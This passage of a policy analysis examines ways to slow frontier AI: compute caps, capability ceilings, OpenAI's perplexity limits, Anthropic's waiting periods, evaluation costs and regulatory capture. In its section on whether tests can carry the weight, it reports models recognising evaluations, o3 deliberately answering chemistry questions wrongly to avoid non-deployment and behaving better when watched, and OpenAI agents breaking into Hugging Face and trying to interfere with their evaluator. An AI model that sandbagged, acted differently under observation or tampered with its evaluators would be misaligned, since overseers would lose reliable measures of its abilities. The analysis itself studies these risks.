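If efficiency tripled each year and the cap stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP for two years, developers could then train models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, that figure would be 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is not far below the computing power used to train Grok 4. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would remain effective for longer. Without restrictions on research, however, developers could train a model as capable as Grok 4 within that limit between five and six years after Grok 4's release if efficiency tripled each year, or after about three and a half years if it grew sixfold. The estimates for MIRI's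 limit assume that the gains apply equally to training runs of that size.

Limits on chips have to fall too. If efficiency triples each year, the 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside monitored sites would have to fall to five after one year and two after two years. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind these models, might need so little compute that no plausible cap would stop it.

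Better algorithms also shorten the effect of a cap on capabilities R and D. In the example cut from 64 to 15 per cent, a company's compute for capabilities grows 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and returns to its starting level in about nine months.

A cap may slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to try out ideas. If it slowed efficiency growth from threefold to twofold a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall only to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two years to offset that growth. A cap on capabilities R&D limits experiments directly, while a cap on single training runs does not, and may even free up chips for them. But scarce compute gives researchers more reason to look for efficiency gains. Nobody has tried either kind of cap on frontier developers, so any estimate of the size of these effects is a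 guess.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take a lot of compute, and it involves the same kind of computation as responding to customers. A cap on training therefore has to specify whether this computation counts. The MIRI draft classes reinforcement learning as training and limits it to 10²³ FLOP when it follows the main run.

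A developer could get around a cap on capabilities R&D by passing the work to another company. For example, that company could use the developer's model to generate and grade thousands of attempts, then sell the results back. The developer would record the compute as used to serve customers. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. Even under a complete pause, a company might generate data in advance and train on it once the pause ended.

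Developers can also get around a cap on training by using more computing power for inference, the running of a finished model. They can let a model reason for longer, or run many copies and select the best answer. Longer reasoning only partly replaces training, because it requires extra computing power for every question, but it may still be good enough for valuable work such as AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on large training runs remaining necessary and that this may already be changing.

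Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model may require few operations of its own, but its abilities come partly from the operations that produced the larger one. If existing frontier models stay in use after a ban on large training runs, developers could distil them into new models below the limit. Aguirre's accounting method, described in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, would make this harder because it counts all the computations that causally contributed to a model's output. A distilled model's total would then include the larger model's training, but auditors would need reliable records of where its training data came from.

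A limit on total chips covers all three methods, because each uses chips. It also limits ordinary service to customers, which can look the same as those methods to an outside observer.

### Compute or capability as the measure

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Compute thresholds were by then common in rules that require developers to report or test their models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended them, arguing that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Regulators could therefore use a threshold to choose which models to examine and to spare small companies the burden.

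That pattern has since become less reliable, as OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it did to train GPT-4.5. Transformer also argued that compute alone should not determine whether a company may release a model. A compute cap goes further than a rule that triggers testing, because it can bar a company from training a model at all. An error in the threshold therefore has worse consequences than an unnecessary test.

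Anthropic's Dario Amodei would tie the limits to capability. On 30 November 2026 he published five principles for legislation. The last would let authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a model's danger depends heavily on how developers build it, including how carefully they train it and what safeguards they add. If so, a cap on the number of operations would restrict careful and careless developers alike, while a limit linked to safeguards would let the careful ones continue. He also opposes a complete pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in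 medicine. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) compares the similar plan in his first essay to a speed limit. Developers could continue but would have to pass tests before crossing certain capability levels. Amodei thought gaining a year or two this way could be especially valuable for safety work.

Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. If tests reveal a dangerous ability only after training, governments have to control how people use the existing model as well as any further training. A compute cap can stop a run before it starts, though it will also stop some harmless ones. The MIRI draft combines the two methods by also letting the technical body pause a permitted run because of what the model can do.

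Developers might also manipulate the evidence. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could deliberately make its models underperform in tests, but expects that auditors could detect this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, and that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

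Some politicians want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei by calling for a law against AI "too powerful for humans to control". This limit is also based on capability, so officials would need a way to recognise such a system, preferably before anyone had finished training it.

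The AI Futures Project sees advantages in each method. A limit on compute shares applies to all frontier companies equally, so a hostile government would struggle to use it against one of them. However, a constant share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, when delay is less valuable. It also gives developers no reason to choose a safer but less efficient design. The project would ideally limit each company's assessed risk, but this requires competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies.

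### Setting, lowering and lifting the cap

A useful cap has to change, so someone needs the authority to change it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could alter the compute thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

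This procedure allows a quick response to a sudden discovery but works less well against steady progress. If efficiency triples each year, the cap needs repeated cuts, and either country could prevent one by refusing to approve it. The old limit would then return, even though it would now permit more capable models. The naval powers had a similar difficulty and took eight years to agree on limits for cruisers. An agreement could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless both countries voted to stop, so that neither could block a cut alone.

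Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting them include several years of success in solving alignment problems, which involve making AI behave as humans intend, and strong controls on misuse. Countries could easily disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement might end. He distinguishes conditions for raising the limit from those for ending the agreement, and expects the limit to rise in gradual steps. He examined earlier treaties on arms control and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none specified how to tell when it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mainly set out how a country could leave early.

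A fixed expiry date for a cap is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and developers can prepare to race again in the meantime. The AI Futures Project worries that unused compute could build up under an international agreement and lead to very rapid progress when the agreement ended. If the cap instead ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under the cap would not show that larger models were safe. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with it and be less willing to sign an agreement that gave it the final say.

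Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have to agree on conditions by the end of the term. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. This arrangement gives everyone time to learn how the cap affects safety research, but a country that wants the cap to end can refuse to agree.

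A country could also leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this period partly because the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and a country outside the agreement might catch up that quickly. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, but a battleship took several years to build.

The parties would need to review the cap throughout the five years. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² by the end of the term to hold effective compute steady. If the cap stayed at 10²⁵, the effective compute it allowed would grow 243-fold before the parties had agreed on any conditions for relaxing it.

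## Ceilings and waiting periods based on capability

A ceiling on capability directly limits what AI models can do, whereas a cap on computing power has to fall as algorithms improve and the same computing power produces more capable models. Under a capability ceiling, competitors agree on a measure of capability and a maximum level, test each model, and stop at that level until they meet a stated safety condition. They can then move up to a higher level with a new condition.

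For instance, developers might agree to test whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without help, and to pause development once a model succeeds in half its attempts. They could resume once outside assessors confirmed that the developers' monitoring catches 99 per cent of such attempts. The agreement could fail if the test missed some of the model's ability, if the threshold for pausing was too high, or if the assessors disagreed about what counts as catching an attempt.

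The parties also have to decide when the ceiling applies. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Limiting release would reduce misuse by customers, but developers could still use a model internally, even to build its successor. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a limit on release would not have prevented that attack.

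### One company's policy and a ceiling for all

Some developers already have their own if-then policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a model at the policy's second safety level could give instructions for making biological weapons, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. A model at the third level could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. Anthropic would then have to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so at once, it would have to weaken the model or postpone its release.

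In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might have reached the third level. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. The episode shows that a company can delay a product under its own policy, but this delay was short compared with the months that new safeguards might take.

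A policy like this is unilateral restraint. The company can rewrite it and, unlike under a shared ceiling, may lose customers by following it. OpenAI has complained of this problem. In September 2026, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

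In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all frontier developers would commit not to cross. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers could go beyond the first limit once people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

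Pachocki thinks the need is urgent because AI may soon transform research on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when one model suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks a similarly sudden burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and he doubts that progress in monitoring would keep up.

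He did not propose a figure for the first limit or a starting date (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He also did not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He did offer a possible measure, along with OpenAI's own scores, which companies normally keep secret.

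Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This limit could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved.

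Sam Altman expects monitorability and alignment to constrain progress in the near term, and says that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A limit set relative to human ability needs a measure other than perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, although those models were much less capable than people in most other ways.

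### What a perplexity score means

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains that a model choosing among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

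The table converts the log-perplexity figures in Pachocki's essay, assuming that he used natural logarithms, as is usual. The probabilities are geometric averages.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the actual next token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
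| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Models not yet built | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute as the basis for a cap. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models within a fixed FLOP limit, but a perplexity limit stays as strict as before. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity for this reason, though he was unsure that it was exactly the right measure. A developer can also track perplexity throughout a training run and stop when it reaches the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model.

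Pachocki acknowledges, however, that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 might therefore stop developers just before a dangerous ability, just after it or nowhere near it.

### Why scores are hard to compare

Perplexity can rank models wrongly when they divide text into tokens differently, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model's tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is about one letter of English) and its log-perplexity is 2.0 bits per token, for a perplexity of 2² = 4. A second model's tokens average 5 bytes and its log-perplexity is 2.4 bits per token, for a perplexity of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. The second model is the better predictor despite its higher perplexity, because it averages 2.4/5 = 0.48 bits per byte of text, while the first averages 2.0/4 = 0.50.

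This problem may affect even OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for this. If tokens became 9 per cent longer on average, an equally good predictor's log-perplexity would rise from 0.91 to 0.99, an increase as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Measuring bits per byte removes this difficulty, but scores still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on that sample than one trained mainly on novels, even if they are equally capable overall. Outsiders also cannot verify scores on private code. If OpenAI published the code, rivals could train on it and get better scores without having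 better models.

Companies can still make comparisons if they cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Head Topics reports. But Microsoft's AI chief said that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A neutral body could hold several kinds of secret text and test everyone's models on them. Using several kinds would also make cheating harder. A developer could try to stay under a limit measured only on code by removing some code from its training data, which would worsen the model's score without reducing most of its other abilities.

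### What perplexity leaves out

Reasoning at run time can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores on OpenAI's graph despite being nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress over that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score, they could have built most of the reasoning models of the next three years without reaching it. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations. For this to work, developers would have to stop when a model reached any one of the limits, because in an average, a harmless result on one test could offset a dangerous result on another.

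Equal steps in the score also do not mean equal steps in ability. Some text cannot be predicted, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the error that a model could still eliminate. If it is 0.40, the same step removes 17 per cent. Developers spacing out a series of limits would have to guess how much more capable models could become under each one.

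### A pause between generations

Amodei's thresholds would be set in law, and public agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI instead proposes standards agreed between developers and gives governments no specific role. Amodei did welcome OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

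He also proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones that then do the same. According to Business Standard, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping to develop them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, compared a speed limit on this process to the SALT agreements, which restricted American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and called such a limit just at the edge of the possible.

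Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company will not use it during that period for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The delay would give people time to study a model before it contributed to the next one. Separately, Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

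Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each new generation with the help of the previous one. If all capabilities research stops for 90 days after each model is finished, the cycle lasts 210 days, and the rate at which the developer completes generations falls by 43 per cent. But researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. If they work at half speed, they do 45 days' worth of research in that time, and the cycle lasts only 165 days.

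| Waiting period | Cut in pace if other research stops | If it continues at half speed | If it continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 13% |

Nobody has published figures that would show which column is realistic. That depends on how much faster researchers work with the newest model than with the previous one, not on how much faster they work with AI than without it. If each model is only a modestly better research assistant than the last, the right-hand column is the best guide, and even a 90-day waiting period has a small effect.

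Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI argues that progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams. The same arithmetic gives him some support. If AI help halves the work on each generation from 120 days to 60, a 90-day wait keeps the cycle at 150 days only if all other capabilities research stops during the wait. If that research continues at half speed, the cycle lasts 105 days, which is shorter than the original 120. At 80 per cent speed, researchers would finish the next model in 75 days, before the wait ended. A regulator that wanted a firm limit on pace would have to set a minimum time between generations as well as restrict the use of new models.

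The rule also requires someone to decide which models are capable enough to trigger it, and a developer might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a new generation. Someone also has to separate safety work from capabilities work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic makes this distinction for itself and that outsiders cannot check whether it keeps to the 14 days. Under Larsen and Dean's stricter rule, research that serves both purposes would count as capabilities work.

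A waiting period that applies to all developers leaves a two-month lead at about two months, but it stops the leader from immediately using its newest model to widen the gap. If the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, a rival that matches the leader would not have to wait and could catch up.

### Whether tests can carry the weight

Thresholds and waiting periods both require someone to measure what a model can do. Developers and researchers designed most current tests to compare products or find faults, and several weaknesses of these tests matter more when a score determines whether a company may continue.

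Capability tests go out of date quickly. Pachocki notes that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, and the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7 per cent. A ceiling at 50 per cent would have looked remote in March, but a model passed it within six months.

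The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can remember. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the 62.7 per cent for a standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same day for one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Under a ceiling of 80 per cent, the choice of harness would have decided whether Astra was allowed. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and the foundation uses it for that purpose. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because a criminal would use the best software available. Someone may build a better harness after the test, so a model under the ceiling in the spring could be over it by the autumn without further training.

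Chance also affects whether a model close to the limit stays under it. If the ceiling is 50 per cent on a test of 100 tasks, a model that would succeed at 55 per cent of such tasks in the long run will score below 50 about 13 per cent of the time. If its developer may take five versions of the test and submit the lowest score, the model will get under the ceiling about half the time. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require developers to report every result.

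Longer and more realistic tasks make saturation less likely but give less precise results. Normal Tech, a newsletter about AI, recommends "open-world evaluations", in which a model attempts a long task in the real world. It says that a single run is not scientifically rigorous and calls for better standards for these evaluations. For a ceiling, one success is enough to show that an ability exists, but one failure is very weak evidence that it doesn't. A model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has about a 12 per cent chance of failing all of 20 independent runs.

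Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models are probably better at this, and Pachocki expects further improvement.

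Recognising a test matters if a model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take harmful actions in secret, and the share of tests in which it did so fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But they found that models misbehave less when they believe someone is testing them, so the training may have achieved less than the figures suggest. In one test, which was close to the situation a ceiling would create, o3 learned that it might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry, and it deliberately gave wrong answers.

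Both kinds of distortion can make a ceiling too permissive. A model that hides its ability seems to be below the limit, while one that behaves well only when watched seems to meet the condition for raising it. Outlook India reported that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents even tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them.

Developers have a similar motive to produce low scores, although they usually want high ones to impress customers. This gives a regulator some protection, because a company cannot easily advertise a model's hacking skill while reporting that it has none. This protection is absent for models that a company uses only internally. A developer can get a low score without cheating, by putting little effort into finding the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability.

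Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project conclude that judging models case by case will fail, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. A wide safety margin would partly address this problem. If people fear what a model that scores 80 per cent on some test could do, the ceiling could be set at 40 per cent, measured with the best available harness. Developers would then have to halt some harmless models, and the margin would still not protect against dangers no one had thought to test for.

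### Calls for a ban and for no ceiling

Some critics think a conditional ceiling is too lenient. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Like OpenAI's idea for a limit, the ban is set relative to human abilities, but it would be law and no improvement in safety would lift it.

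Amodei, who opposes even a pause, says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That promise leaves the decision with the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubts Anthropic's commitment even to the milder rules. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Under a ban, officials would still have to recognise the banned systems, but they would not have to judge whether safeguards were good enough to raise the limit.

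Others oppose any ceiling. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complains that Amodei offers much on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the established companies to write the rules and keep others out. In the contest models, however, a ceiling on the level reached helps challengers, though tests that newcomers could not afford would cancel that benefit. His point about officials is harder to answer. A fixed numerical limit leaves them less discretion than a power to block individual models, but it is also easier to game.

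The remaining objection is that a ceiling cannot work unless every serious competitor accepts it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, because several well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to it. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

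Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they waited 90 days after each generation and stopped all other capabilities research during the wait, and China made no matching commitment, they would use up that lead in two to four generations. If research continued at half speed, the lead would last four to eight. It would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down, which they might if they rely partly on copying American methods. A waiting period in one country could therefore provide a year or more for safety work and negotiation, but the disadvantage to that country would grow with each generation.

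## Limiting the cost of evaluation and certification

A ceiling on capability requires tests hard enough to tell the strongest models apart, and such tests are becoming expensive. Developers also use tests to convince customers that a model is good and governments that it is safe. Once every serious competitor can pass a test, passing it no longer distinguishes a model, and customers or officials ask for a harder test. The cost of proving quality or safety can then keep rising, much as the cost of qualifying for a job rises when so many applicants have degrees that employers ask for higher ones.

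### Harder tests and rising bills

Mathematics tests for AI have become harder very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems designed for top human experts. FrontierMath started with several hundred unpublished problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level, and Epoch AI has since added two sets of problems that nobody had solved.

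Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running three tests, on advanced science questions, competition mathematics and fixing software bugs, between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price per token. Each year, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten, but the cost of testing the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, a test that costs $1,000 to run on today's best model would cost between $27,000 and $5.8 million in three years, though growth at the upper end is unlikely to last that long.

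Testing ordinary models has not become so expensive. Some could complete the mathematics test for 10 cents, and the average cost of the software test stayed about the same, although it reached thousands of dollars for a few models. Tests in which a model works alone on long tasks cost more. FrontierMath Erdős, one of Epoch AI's new sets, costs about $20,000 per model.

That is about 0.004 per cent of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so a frontier developer would hardly notice it, but a university group that wanted to test ten models would. Gundlach and colleagues say that such costs have pushed much of this work towards private firms, which do not share all of their data.

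### Tests with a fixed budget

In a fixed-budget test, every model has the same spending limit for each task and fails the task if it reaches the limit before solving it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one with 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours, whichever comes first. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, and four other models solved none.

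Epoch AI then let Astra make further attempts with more money and different set-ups, bringing the total bill to more than $220,000. Astra solved three more problems, for a total of five. The three new solutions each cost between $363 and $1,384, so none would have counted under the $300 limit. Including failed attempts, the extra spending of about $200,000 comes to about $67,000 per new solution.

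Astra's score was therefore 3 per cent under the fixed budget and 7 per cent without it. Someone who saw a rival report 7 per cent without mentioning the budget might conclude that the rival had a better model, when it had only spent more. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI companies announcing mathematical results seldom disclose how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost, so the announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator".

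The ARC Prize Foundation has also limited spending on its puzzles. In December 2024, the limit for its public leaderboard was a total of $10,000 per model. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent within that limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per puzzle. The foundation published both scores, so readers could see how much the extra 12 points had cost.

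It is less clear how much progress in general comes from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, among the models that offered the best value at each price, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant. Holding cost constant made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set a new record, but seven is too few to settle the matter.

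A fixed budget buys better performance as prices fall, just as a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the price of a given performance keeps falling by a factor of five to ten each year, $300 will buy next year what $1,500 to $3,000 buys now, which would have covered every solution Astra found. The organisers must either lower the budget or accept that scores from different years are not comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts spending at the standard prices developers charge for access to their models. A developer could therefore improve its score by cutting its prices, though its customers would then pay less too.

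Producing proof in the form a test requires can cost more than the work itself. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an established result that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. A model with a $300 budget might find a correct argument for $100 and spend the other $200 trying to write it in the required form.

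Budgets also don't prevent tests from becoming less useful over time. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI will have to exclude the solved problems when it compares those models.

A low budget can make tests of dangerous abilities falsely reassuring. The attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI produced with an open-weight model cost roughly $1,000 each, and a test that stopped at $300 would probably have recorded them as failures. A safety test should allow as much as a plausible attacker would spend, even if that is more than a small developer can easily afford.

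### Certification as an entry threshold

If certification cost every developer $20 million, it would add 2 per cent to a training budget of $1 billion but 40 per cent to a budget of $50 million. The $20 million figure is hypothetical, but a developer would spend that much by running 50 tests as expensive as FrontierMath Erdős on each of 20 versions of a model.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a large company might welcome such an expense. A company that cuts prices to drive out its rivals must first lose money and hope to recover it later. If it can raise its rivals' costs instead, it may profit at once, even if its own costs rise too. It gains as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

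In the earlier raffle with free entry and a cap of 5, eight people compete for a prize of 100 and keep 7.5 each on average, when other work pays 6.25. If each competitor must also pay 9 for a certificate, five competitors would each win 20 on average, spend 14 and keep 6, which is less than they could earn elsewhere. So only four compete, and they keep 11 each. These four are better off than they were without the certificate, even though it costs them more than their effort does, because it keeps the other four out.

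In this model, the certificate raises the combined income of all eight people from 60 to 69 because newcomers only divide up a fixed prize. Real newcomers, however, may offer lower prices or better products, which customers lose if certification keeps those newcomers out.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of AI safety rules often accuse the leading companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear, and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The newsletter AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a moat that would lock out competitors through compliance costs.

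The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slower pace would let the established companies cut their spending without fear that more aggressive competitors would overtake them. The contest models support this, since a cap saves rivals money only as long as others stay out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation but doubts that the AI industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow.

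The critics also point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to verify safety, submit to an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. AI Central argues that the leading developers already had all of this, so a law based on the accord would cost them little, but smaller companies would have to build it from scratch. The accord is voluntary and sets no deadlines or penalties, so it has not yet imposed that cost on anyone.

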